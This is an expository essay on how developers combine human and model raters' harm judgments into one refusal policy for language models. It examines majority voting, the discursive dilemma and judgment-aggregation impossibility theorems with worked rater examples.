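# Combining raters' judgments of harmful content into one model policy, and the limits set by social choice theory

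## How raters' labels become one content policy

Developers of large language models train them to answer most requests and to refuse some, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. To decide what the model should refuse, they ask people, and increasingly other language models, to read prompts and responses and judge which are harmful. These raters disagree a good deal, but the developer usually trains one model with one standard, and so needs a procedure to combine their judgments. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. It goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival ways of counting votes. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no procedure can meet certain short lists of reasonable demands together. How far these theorems apply to content policy depends on how developers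 collect and combine labels.

### Where the judgments merge

The simplest case is a safety classifier, a model that reads a prompt or a response and marks it safe or unsafe. For one such classifier, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a test set built from 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Three annotators judged each pair independently, and a majority vote fixed the label. The team discarded items on which all three gave different answers, which was possible because they could answer "unsure". The much larger training set, 86,759 items, relies heavily on machine labels. When the team checked 500 of GPT-4's labels against the human majority, the two matched on 92% of items for prompt harm but only 82% for response harm. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a later classifier, reuses the training labels unchanged and describes them as human-annotated, although machines supplied many of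 them.

A majority vote is only one possible threshold. For *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for localized content, the developers used three language models as raters and compared labeling a text unsafe when two of the three flagged it with doing so only when all three did. They chose the unanimous rule for their training data because it gave more accurate labels. Researchers can also reduce graded ratings to a yes/no label for training, as in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), where annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

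The merging is harder to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes everybody's picks reflect a single true reward function, with some noise. If the picks come from people who want different things, fitting that one function amounts to using a voting rule that nobody chose. Under some conditions, the rule is a version of the Borda count, which gives a response credit for each alternative it beats.

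### Sparrow and labelling by rule

Developers can also write the policy as a set of rules and have raters apply them one at a time. An early example is Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent from 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes training it with 23 short rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". A participant received one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then recorded whether it had.

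The team compared judging dialogues against specific rules with giving a single overall verdict on one general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 dialogues, about half from participants who tried to make the model break one specific rule and half from participants who tried to make it break the general one. Other raters then judged the dialogues against every rule, with two raters per rule. Agreement on whether a dialogue broke *any* specific harm rule was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the general rule was 0.37 for the same dialogues. Specific rules also made better training data. A classifier that took the rule as part of its input separated violating from compliant dialogues with an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing), against 0.77 for a general safety classifier. However, at least 19 of the dialogues that targeted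 the general rule contained harms that no specific rule mentioned.

When raters judge each criterion in a harm policy separately, such as whether intent is evident, their judgments must still be combined into a final verdict of "refuse" or "answer". Within one project, Glaese and colleagues did this in several ways. For the classifier comparison, they counted a dialogue as breaking a rule if either of two raters thought it did, and as unsafe if it broke any rule. To choose among candidate responses, Sparrow multiplied the geometric mean of the predicted compliance scores by a term for how much raters would like the response. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added the arithmetic mean of the compliance scores to a preference score.

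These formulas can rank the same two responses differently. For example, if response A has compliance scores of 1.0 and 0.5 on two rules and response B has 0.74 on both, A ranks higher under the ordinary mean (0.75 to 0.74), but B ranks higher under the geometric mean (0.74 to 0.71). The raters' answers do not determine which formula is right.

Work after Sparrow has continued to use this approach. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a grader model estimates whether each yes/no proposition on a list is true of a response, and written rules rank responses by which propositions are true of them. *RUBAS* (2026) applies binary criteria to AI agents' actions and combines the results using fixed weights. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each prompt, giving a result for each item and then an overall safety verdict.

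### The vocabulary and the axioms

The theorems use the terms defined here, most of which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. The *agenda* is the set of yes/no questions the raters judge, together with their negations and any logical links among them. Each rater *i* has a *judgment set* Jᵢ, the answers that rater accepts. The list of all raters' judgment sets, ⟨J₁, …, Jₙ⟩, is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* F assigns each profile one collective judgment set or one policy. A *policy* is a function that gives every possible prompt a treatment, in the simplest case "answer" or "refuse".

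An aggregation rule in this sense is a lookup table that gives one decision for each profile, meaning each possible combination of raters' labels. If three raters each give one prompt one of two labels, there are 2³ = 8 profiles. If each profile must lead to "answer" or "refuse", there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, most of them unreasonable. The table covers only a fixed set of raters and a fixed agenda of questions, but a policy has to cover every prompt anyone might type. In practice, the trained model fills that gap by generalizing.

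Axioms cut the 256 down. These are the ones that matter for harm labels:

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns a result for every profile in which each rater is complete and consistent | Three raters refuse everything about drugs, two refuse nothing, and the rule still has to work |
| Anonymity | Swapping raters' identities does not change the result | A toxicologist's "harmful" on a poison prompt counts as much as a student's |
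| Independence | The collective judgment on a question depends only on the raters' judgments on that question | The label on a lock-picking prompt stays put when raters change their minds about malware |
| Systematicity | Independence, plus the same decision pattern for every question, including a question and its negation | If three votes of five establish "harmful", three of five also establish "not harmful" and "shows intent" |
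| Unanimity | If all raters agree on a judgment, the collective adopts it | Five out of five say "harmful", so the collective label is "harmful" |
| Monotonicity | Extra support never overturns an accepted judgment | If a 3–2 vote leads to refusal, so does a 4–1 vote |
| Collective rationality | The collective judgments are complete and consistent | The policy cannot hold that a prompt shows intent, that intent requires refusal, and that the model should answer |

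Some theorems use a weaker form of unanimity, which applies only when all raters agree on every question. With unrestricted domain and independence, the two forms are equivalent, because the result on one question cannot depend on how raters judge other questions.

The pipelines above already violate some of these conditions. Rao and colleagues discarded items without two matching votes, which gives up completeness for those items. The rule in *LionGuard* satisfies independence but breaks systematicity, because "unsafe" needs three votes and "safe" needs one. Independence is also a stronger condition than it seems. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, says that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can be merged one at a time if raters' preferences on each do not depend on the others. It adds that they often do, since a very helpful answer may by its nature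 carry some risk of harm.

### Error or a difference of values

Two raters can label a prompt differently for quite different reasons, and the argument for majority voting changes with the reason.

Suppose first that the prompt really is harmful or really is not, and raters sometimes get it wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem covers this case. It assumes that each rater is right with the same probability *p*, above one half and below one, whatever the truth is, and that given the truth the raters err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single rater, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of raters grows. For five raters at 70% accuracy, the chance that at least three are right is

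10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

Three such raters reach 78%.

This gain depends on several conditions. Majority rule is the most reliable rule when harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. If only one prompt in ten is harmful, a prompt that these same raters vote "harmful" by 3–2 has a 21% chance of being harmful, and a 4–1 vote raises that to 59%. Requiring more than a simple majority can therefore make sense even if the only aim is to correct errors. Raters must also be right more often than not. If they are right only 40% of the time, as might happen with coded slang that few of them know, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes it worse. The assumption that raters err independently is shakier. Raters who all follow the same badly worded instruction will tend to make the same mistakes, and so, quite possibly,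 will three language models trained on much the same text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument by Franz Dietrich that nobody can have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions, competence and independence, at once, even where both are true.

All of this assumes that there is an objectively correct answer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. If one rater thinks adults may read about drug doses and another thinks a chatbot should never discuss them, there may be no correct label to find. Hiring more raters then only gives a more precise picture of opinion in the pool.

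Majority rule still has the advantage of overruling the fewest people, but counting people this way treats every rater as having the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, the rule that maximizes total welfare weights each vote by its stake. If three raters mildly want an answer (stake 1 each) and two badly want a refusal (stake 2 each), the weighted count is 3 to 4 and the model refuses. It is unclear whether a content policy should count stakes, and whose it should count. Raters mostly judge what *other* people may see, which the Stanford chapter calls a "nosy" preference, so the rater's own stake may not be the relevant one. On this reading, choosing the rule is a moral decision that collecting more labels cannot settle.

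Real label sets mix different kinds of disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement into operational failures, where the rater misunderstood the task or did it badly, ambiguity in the written policy, and differences in values. Better training and quality control help with operational failures, and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but differences in values call for deliberation about whose view to follow. A majority vote treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, since making a vague clause precise often means choosing between competing values.

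It is hard to tell from labels alone whether raters disagree because of mistakes or because of different values. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried to do so using HateXplain, a set of social-media posts in which three raters labelled each post and highlighted the words that led to their choice. They examined posts where raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is evidence against careless reading. It is weaker evidence for a clash of values, because a rater can read closely and still misunderstand the instructions. Muhumuza and colleagues also accept that, with three raters per post, they cannot separate genuine differences in threshold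 from noise.

### One prompt on its own

Majority rule has strong theoretical support when raters choose between two treatments for a single prompt. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only aggregation rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Neutrality means that if every rater flips their vote, the result flips. Positive responsiveness means that when votes shift towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie becomes a win for that option. The proof does not assume that there is a correct answer, so it applies whether raters disagree because of errors or because they hold different values.

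Majority rule cannot contradict itself when raters judge a single prompt. The only options are "refuse" and its negation, "answer". They cannot both win more than half the votes, and with an odd number of raters one of them must. The collective judgment is therefore complete and consistent for every profile of votes. Independence, which requires the result on each question to depend only on the votes on that question, holds automatically because there is only one question. Separate majority votes on a thousand prompts also give a complete and consistent judgment, provided no logical link connects the prompts.

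Developers may still have good reason to abandon majority rule, and when they do, they usually give up neutrality. Under a rule that marks a text unsafe only if all raters agree, disagreement leads to a "safe" label. Under the either-of-two rule used for Sparrow's dialogues, it leads to an "unsafe" label. If raters are independent and each is 70% accurate, the unanimous rule with three raters wrongly flags about 3% of harmless items and misses 66% of harmful ones. The either-of-two rule wrongly flags 51% and misses 9%, while a majority of three wrongly flags 22% and misses 22%. None of these rules is paradoxical, and which is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

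The impossibility theorems must therefore apply because of other features of the problem. A written policy can link a verdict to several criteria, and the majority's answers on those criteria can then contradict the majority's verdict. A developer may want more than two treatments, such as a refusal, a full answer and an answer without the dangerous details. And nobody has labelled most of the prompts a deployed model will receive.

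Conitzer and colleagues raised these problems with alignment researchers in a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They asked which people should give feedback, in what form, and how a developer should combine it, and they argued that social choice theory already had tools for all three questions. Their central proposal adds an explicit step to RLHF. A jury, rather than one evaluator, ranks the responses to a prompt, a stated function F merges the rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. In another version, a model learns to predict each evaluator's ratings, and F combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the people the system affects. They also suggest treating written principles as the voters, which is similar to how Sparrow used its rules. They are undecided about anonymity, the requirement to treat all evaluators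 equally, because some evaluators know more than others and some copy others. They do not say which F a developer should pick.

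## Theorems on linked yes/no judgments: when majority labels contradict one another

### Seven raters and one request

Suppose a written policy requires the model to refuse a request if and only if the answer would give the user real capability to cause harm (C) and the request shows intent to harm (I). Seven raters read a question about disabling an alarm. Each judges whether C and I hold, then gives the verdict the policy implies.

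| Raters | Real capability (C)? | Intent to harm (I)? | Refuse (R)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | yes | yes | yes |
| Two | yes | no | no |
| Two | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–2 | yes, 5–2 | no, 4–3 |

Every rater applied the policy correctly, but the majority judgments, taken together, violate it. Most raters judged that the request gives capability, most that it shows intent, and most that the model should answer, though no rater accepted all three.

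Hiring more raters does not help, since seven thousand raters split in the same proportions produce the same contradiction. A larger pool can make a contradiction more likely. If each rater decided each criterion by an independent coin toss, the majority labels would contradict one another about 9% of the time with three raters, 18% with seven, and close to 25% with a very large pool. Real raters don't judge at random, and contradictions will rarely arise on clear-cut prompts, but they may not be rare on contested ones.

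Legal scholars came across the pattern in courts with several judges. In a 1993 example by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. Damages require both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, one finds only a contract, and one finds only a breach. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on damages, but loses if it votes on each issue and applies the law to the results. Kornhauser had named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. Many later authors trace the paradox to a 1986 paper by the pair, but Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that it does not appear there.

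The philosopher Philip Pettit restated the problem in 2001 as the *discursive dilemma*, the name used here. Mongin distinguishes this from the doctrinal paradox, which is a clash between two procedures and requires a distinction between the issues and the case. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of majority judgments, regardless of which ones count as reasons. The theorems grew out of Pettit's version.

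The legal version still illustrates the choice a developer would face. If raters vote on the verdict, the result reflects what each would have decided alone, and in this case the model answers. Having them vote on the criteria instead guarantees that the verdict is based on reasons included in the policy, but then the model refuses.

Each condition for a conclusion can have majority support even when everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, yet every condition has a two-to-one majority in favor. The same can happen with a harm policy that calls for refusal only when three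 criteria are all met. With ten such criteria, 90% of raters could accept each one while no rater wanted a refusal.

### A cap on refusals

The same problem can arise without any criteria. Suppose a developer worried about over-refusal tells raters that the model may refuse at most two of three related prompts. The first rater flags prompts 1 and 2 for refusal, the second flags 1 and 3, and the third flags 2 and 3. Each rater stays within the limit, but two of the three raters flag each prompt, so under majority rule the model refuses all three and exceeds the limit.

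The two examples share the feature that matters, the size of their smallest contradiction. A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of judgments that cannot all hold together, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. For the criteria policy, "real capability", "intent" and "answer" form such a set. For the cap, "refuse 1", "refuse 2" and "refuse 3" do. Both sets have three members.

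### Where majority voting is safe

When the number of raters is odd and at least three, majority voting gives consistent judgments for every profile if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, credits this result to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

To prove one direction, suppose no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, but the majority judgments contradict one another. Then the majority judgments contain a minimal inconsistent set with one or two members. It cannot have one member, because a majority of raters accepted that judgment and no consistent rater accepts a judgment that contradicts itself. So it has two members, each accepted by more than half of the raters. Two majorities of the same group always share at least one person, so at least one rater accepted both judgments. That rater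 was inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that every rater is consistent.

For the other direction, take a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members and pick three of them. Divide the raters into three groups, each with fewer than half of the raters. Each group rejects a different one of the three chosen judgments and accepts everything else in the set. Every rater is consistent, because dropping any one member of the set removes the contradiction. But fewer than half of the raters reject any given judgment, so the majority accepts the whole contradictory set. The seven raters above are divided this way, with three rejecting "answer", two rejecting "intent" and two rejecting "capability".

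This gives a simple test for a content policy. The rule "if A is harmful, so is B" is safe because it creates only one contradiction, between the pair "A is harmful" and "B is not harmful". "Treat A and B alike", which a developer might want for paraphrases, creates two such pairs and is also safe. A developer can safely combine any number of these rules. For example, combining "if A is harmful, so is B" with "if B is harmful, so is D" creates a new contradiction between "A is harmful" and "D is not harmful", which is again a pair.

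Majority labels can contradict one another when a policy joins criteria with "and" or "or". For example, if a policy requires refusal exactly when at least one of two rules is broken, the judgments "rule 1 is intact", "rule 2 is intact" and "refuse" form a minimal inconsistent set of three. A cap of one refusal is safe because any two refusals break it. A cap of two or more is unsafe if it covers more prompts than the number of refusals it allows.

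The safe rules are safe only if the developer fixes them in advance. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives an example in which the members of a government also vote on the link between two propositions. Raters of prompts A and B would similarly judge whether A is harmful, whether the link "if A is harmful, so is B" holds, and whether B is harmful. A third of them accept all three propositions, a third accept only that A is harmful, and a third accept only the link. The majority then holds that A is harmful, that the link holds, and that B is not harmful.

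Testing a long policy is harder than testing a short one. Endriss reports that deciding whether an arbitrary agenda passes the two-member test is complete for a complexity class that probably lies above NP, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, and for a policy with only a few criteria, a person can list the minimal inconsistent sets by hand.

### The List–Pettit theorem

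List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can always avoid these contradictions if it keeps certain features of majority voting. Suppose the agenda contains two independent criteria, C and I, the compound judgment "C and I", and the negations of all three. Then no aggregation rule satisfies unrestricted domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together. The policy above makes "refuse" equivalent to "C and I", so the theorem applies to it. List notes that the result also holds when "C or I" or "if C then I" replaces "C and I".

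Endriss's version of the proof starts from the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, if equally many raters accept each of two judgments, the collective must accept both or neither.

Now suppose the seven raters split slightly differently. Three accept both criteria, one accepts only C, one accepts only I, and two accept neither. Four raters accept C, four accept I, and four say "answer", so the collective must accept all three judgments or none. Accepting all three violates the policy. If the collective accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the three negations, "no real capability", "no intent" and "refuse", which together also violate the policy.

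For any odd number *n* of raters, the same argument works with (*n* − 1)/2 raters who accept both criteria, one who accepts only C, one who accepts only I, and (*n* − 3)/2 who accept neither. Each of the three judgments then has (*n* + 1)/2 supporters. The failure is simpler with an even number of raters. If half of them accept C and half reject it, the collective must either accept both C and its negation or accept neither.

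The earlier seven-rater example would not have been enough for this proof. In that example, five raters accepted each criterion but only four said "answer", so a rule could treat these judgments differently. A rule that requires five votes for any judgment accepts both criteria and leaves the verdict open, since neither "refuse" nor "answer" has five votes. It avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, which is awkward because the model has to either answer or refuse.

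The proof does not require that a rule respect unanimity, or that extra support help a judgment, so the theorem also covers perverse rules such as following the minority. The proof does assume that raters are perfectly logical. List and Pettit remark that this makes the result stronger, because a rule that fails on logical judgments will also fail when it must handle illogical ones as well.

Systematicity is the weak point. Mongin argues that it has no normative standing and is useful mainly as a technical device. He seems right about harm labels, since a developer who thinks a missed harm is worse than a needless refusal has good reason to require fewer votes for "shows intent" than for "does not show intent". The more important question is what happens if the rule has to satisfy only independence, which allows a different standard for each question.

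### What the agenda has to look like

The later theorems address this by classifying agendas. They also replace anonymity with the much weaker condition that the rule not be a *dictatorship*, a rule whose collective judgments always match those of one fixed rater, whatever the others think. A pipeline that gathers seven sets of labels but always uses the senior reviewer's is a dictatorship, even if that reviewer has good judgment.

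The theorems use three properties of an agenda. An agenda is *non-simple* if it has a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members, in other words if majority voting can fail on it. It is *even-number-negatable* if reversing an even number of members makes one of its minimal inconsistent sets consistent. The set "capability, intent, answer" meets this condition because reversing the first two gives "no capability, no intent, answer", which is consistent.

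The last property concerns chains of reasoning. One judgment *conditionally entails* another if accepting the first together with certain other judgments on the agenda forces the second, and those other judgments do not settle either one on their own. For instance, "capability" conditionally entails "refuse", given "intent". An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every judgment to every other, including its own negation.

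List presents the following four results together. Nehring and Puppe proved two of them, Franz Dietrich and List proved one, and Dokow and Holzman proved one in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010). All four assume unrestricted domain, collective rationality and at least three raters.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships, and rules that always reverse one rater's judgments | Dietrich and List |
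| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

Each row is an exact characterization, so if the agenda lacks the stated property, some other rule meets the conditions. The conditions on the rule in the last two rows closely match those in Arrow's theorem on rankings, which belongs with the results on grades and harm categories.

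The even-number condition excludes very little. Dokow and Holzman show that an agenda fails it only when all its links are parity requirements, such as "an even number of these three prompts must be refused". On such an agenda, the collective can accept a judgment whenever an odd number of raters do. The result is consistent, but one more vote for refusal can turn a refusal into an answer. They call this escape "narrow and unattractive", and monotonicity rules it out. Dokow and Holzman call their theorem and Nehring and Puppe's logically incomparable, because theirs assumes less about the rule and more about the agenda, though Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes it as a generalization of Nehring and Puppe's.

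### Policies that use only "and", or only "or"

The seven-rater policy is non-simple, so only dictatorship satisfies both systematicity and monotonicity. But the policy is not totally blocked. In their first example, Dokow and Holzman list every conditional entailment in a conjunction of two propositions. None leads from a "no" to a "yes", so no chain of entailments can go from a "yes" to a "no" and back. Some independent, unanimous and non-dictatorial rule must therefore exist.

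One such rule accepts "capability", "intent" or "refuse" only if every rater accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The collective then refuses exactly when every rater votes to refuse, which happens exactly when every rater accepts both capability and intent. The collective judgments are complete and always fit the policy. For the seven raters in the first example, the collective finds neither capability nor intent, so the model answers.

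The rule treats all raters alike and satisfies independence. Of the conditions in the List–Pettit theorem, it breaks only systematicity, because a "yes" needs seven votes and a "no" needs one. Its serious drawback is that any single rater can block a refusal. Suppose each rater is right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. All seven raters would then find both criteria met in only 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, of the requests that meet both. The model would answer the other 77%.

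A threshold of five votes out of seven for each criterion does not work. The five raters who accept "capability" and the five who accept "intent" may have only three members in common. Only those three would vote to refuse, but the policy would require the collective to refuse, so three votes must be enough for "refuse". Now suppose all seven raters accept "intent" but only three accept "capability". Those three vote to refuse, so the collective refuses, and the policy then requires it to accept "capability" on three votes. By the same reasoning, three votes are enough for "intent". But if three raters accept only "capability" and three others accept only "intent", the collective must refuse although nobody voted to, which violates unanimity. Versions of this argument rule out every threshold below seven. If all raters are to count equally, requiring full agreement is the only independent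 and unanimous rule for a policy of this form.

Mongin reports a more general result by Nehring and Puppe. It applies to agendas that contain some criteria and at least one genuine compound of them. If a monotone, independent rule for such an agenda can produce every possible set of collective judgments, then at least one rater has a veto over at least one judgment.

For a purely disjunctive policy, where breaking any one rule calls for refusal, the reverse method works, in which a judgment of "broken" or "refuse" is accepted if any rater accepts it. Glaese and colleagues used this method for Sparrow, with either of two raters being enough, so their labels could not contradict one another. But false alarms add up quickly. If each rater wrongly saw a breach of a given rule 2% of the time, independently, then with 23 rules and two raters per rule, the method would mark about 60% of harmless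 dialogues as unsafe.

A cap on refusals is easier to satisfy. If the model may refuse at most two of three prompts, and each of seven raters keeps to that limit, they cast at most 14 flags in total. A rule that refuses a prompt only when five or more raters flag it would need at least 15 flags to refuse all three, so it cannot break the cap.

### Policies that mix "and" with "or"

A realistic policy is likely to use both "and" and "or". Suppose the model must refuse if the request gives real capability and shows intent, or if the content would be unlawful whatever its purpose (L), so that R holds if and only if (C and I) or L. Both rules that worked above fail for this policy.

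| Rule | Raters | C | I | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if all accept | Four | yes | yes | no | yes |
| | Three | no | no | yes | yes |
| | *Collective* | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Accept if any accepts | Four | yes | no | no | no |
| | Three | no | yes | no | no |
| | *Collective* | yes | yes | no | **no** |

If all raters must agree, the group refuses even though it accepts no ground for refusing. Under the any-rater rule, the group finds both capability and intent but still answers.

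Nor does it help to set a separate threshold for each of the four questions. Applying the test of Dokow and Holzman to this policy shows that the agenda is totally blocked. Writing ¬ for "not", one closed chain passes through all eight judgments:

R → C → ¬I → ¬R → ¬L → I → ¬C → L → R

- If the model must refuse and L is false, the request must give capability (R → C).
- If it gives capability but the model should answer, there is no intent (C → ¬I).
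- Without intent, and with L false, the model should answer (¬I → ¬R).
- If it should answer, L is false, with no further condition (¬R → ¬L).
- If L is false but the model must refuse, there is intent (¬L → I).
- If there is intent but the model should answer, there is no capability (I → ¬C).
- Without capability, a refusal must rest on L (¬C → L).
- And L requires refusal (L → R).

The agenda is also even-number-negatable because, as before, reversing "capability" and "intent" in the set "capability, intent, answer" leaves a consistent set. Both conditions hold, so every independent and unanimous rule for this policy is a dictatorship.

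The proof for this case shows why the chain matters. A group of raters is *decisive* for a judgment if the collective accepts that judgment whenever exactly that group accepts it. Suppose a group is decisive for "refuse". Suppose also that everyone accepts "intent" and rejects L, while all the group's members and no one else accept "capability". Then exactly those members vote to refuse, and the collective refuses because the group is decisive. The collective also rejects L by unanimity, so under the policy it must accept "capability". Only the group accepts "capability", so the group is decisive for that judgment too. The same reasoning applies to each arrow in the chain, so the same groups are decisive for all eight judgments. The chain therefore forces the rule to treat all questions alike, although the theorem does not assume this.

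The overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive. If the first group accepts "capability", the second accepts "intent", and nobody accepts L, the collective must refuse, even though only raters in both groups vote to refuse. Taking overlaps repeatedly gives a smallest decisive group, contained in all the others. This group is not empty, because a collective that accepted a judgment nobody held would break unanimity.

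Suppose this smallest group had two or more members, including a rater A. The collective has to accept either a judgment or its negation on any question, so either A alone is decisive or all the other raters together are. If A alone is decisive, there is a smaller decisive group. If the others are decisive, their overlap with the smallest group is also decisive, and it is smaller because it excludes A. Both cases are impossible, so the smallest group is a single rater. This rater is a dictator because any group containing them must also be decisive. Otherwise the group's complement would be decisive, and the complement has no overlap with the rater.

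The same test applies to other mixed policies. "Refuse if there is capability, and either intent or L" is also totally blocked. "Refuse if there is capability and intent, unless the user is a verified professional" avoids total blockage because "not a verified professional" acts as a third joint criterion, and full agreement on all three still works.

Dictatorship follows here only because the collective verdict must depend solely on the raters' votes on the verdict. A developer can drop that requirement and avoid the contradiction by taking majority votes on C, I and L and computing the verdict from the results. Under this policy, the computed verdict never overrides a unanimous one. If majorities accept C and I, at least one rater accepts both and votes to refuse, so the raters are not unanimous against refusal. If every rater votes to refuse, those who reject L must accept both C and I,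 so a majority against L is also a majority for C and I, and the computed verdict is still to refuse.

That protection disappears with three joint criteria, as in the pay example, where every employee voted no but the computed verdict was yes. Mongin proved that, for a certain class of such richer agendas, dictatorship is again the only possibility if independence applies only to the basic criteria but unanimity applies to every judgment.

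Mongin takes this as a reason to doubt unanimity. Suppose a policy lists three grounds for refusal, and each of three raters accepts only one, different from the others'. All three vote to refuse, but no ground has majority support. Mongin calls such agreement spurious because the raters' reasons are incompatible, and thinks it should carry less weight. Whether a developer should agree depends partly on what the label is for. If the model only has to answer or refuse, three votes for refusal are hard to ignore. If it must also tell the user which rule the request broke, it can't give a ground that most raters accept.

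## Which aggregation rules survive, and the axiom each gives up

Any rule that keeps labels consistent under a policy with linked criteria must break at least one condition in the theorems, and which condition it breaks determines how it fails. The seven raters are a good test because majority voting gives inconsistent labels for them. Three find both real capability (C) and intent (I), two find only capability, and two find only intent, so each criterion passes 5–2 but refusal fails 4–3.

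### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

Under the *premise-based* rule, raters vote only on the criteria, and the developer works out the verdict from the policy. Capability and intent both pass, so the model refuses. The rule gives up independence, and therefore systematicity, because the verdict depends on votes about other questions. In return, as Endriss explains, the result is always complete and consistent if the number of raters is odd, the criteria are not logically linked, and the criteria settle every other judgment.

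Under the *conclusion-based* rule, raters vote only on the verdict, and the model answers. This gives up completeness because the rule produces no collective judgment on capability or intent. Of the four raters in the majority, two deny intent and two deny capability, so the developer has no shared reason to give a user for the decision. The developer also has no labels for training a classifier on either criterion.

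Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, report an argument that voting on the criteria is more likely to give the right verdict than voting on the verdict itself. The argument applies Condorcet's jury theorem, with its assumptions, to each criterion separately. Suppose seven raters are each right about each criterion 70% of the time. If a request really meets both criteria, the premise-based rule leads to a refusal 76% of the time. A single rater gets both criteria right 49% of the time, so a vote on the verdict leads to a refusal 48% of the time.

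The conclusion-based rule does better, however, on requests that the model should answer. If a request meets exactly one criterion, the model wrongly refuses 11% of the time under the premise-based rule and 4% under the conclusion-based rule. When all four combinations of the criteria are equally common, the premise-based rule is right 88% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 85%. If few requests meet both criteria, which seems likely for ordinary users, the conclusion-based rule makes fewer mistakes overall but still misses about half of the dangerous requests.

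Under the premise-based rule, someone must also decide which questions count as criteria. For example, a policy might define real capability as information that is both detailed and hard to find elsewhere. Raters could then vote on capability itself or on its two parts, and the results can differ for the same reason that votes on criteria and verdicts differ.

Whoever writes the rating form therefore has some control over the verdict. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, calls this agenda manipulation and gives an example about a government budget that carries over to the seven raters. Suppose the form asks whether the request gives capability and whether the model should refuse. The majority says yes to the first and no to the second, so the model answers. Now suppose the second question instead asks whether capability should decide this case, so that the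 model refuses if the request gives capability and answers if it doesn't. The three raters who want a refusal say yes, and so do the two who find no capability and want an answer. The majority now says yes to both questions, so the model refuses, even though no rater has changed any opinion.

Dietrich shows that independence stops anyone from reversing a judgment by adding or removing *other* questions, provided the method for deciding that judgment stays the same. It does not stop someone from reversing a judgment by replacing one question with another, as in the example. A stronger condition would apply independence to every judgment that the answers on the form settle, whether or not the form asks about it directly. But if a form has even two questions that are not trivially related, the only complete and consistent rules that meet this condition are dictatorships and rules that give the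 same result whatever the raters say.

### Settling questions in a fixed order

The premise-based rule is a special case of what List calls a *sequential priority* rule. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority vote, unless its earlier answers already settle it.

The three questions can be taken in six orders, which give three different results. If the verdict comes last, both criteria pass and the model refuses. If intent comes last, the model answers and capability passes, so under the policy the collective has to find no intent, although five of the seven raters found it. If capability comes last, the collective has to deny capability instead. In each case, the collective overrides the majority on the last question.

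Settling propositions in a fixed order gives up independence. Its main drawback is that whoever chooses the order can use it to control the verdict, so the order needs a justification. List notes that propositions can differ in status, as constitutional principles do from ordinary laws, and a developer could reasonably settle whether content is unlawful before anything else. A fixed order also saves work, because nobody needs to judge intent once the capability test fails.

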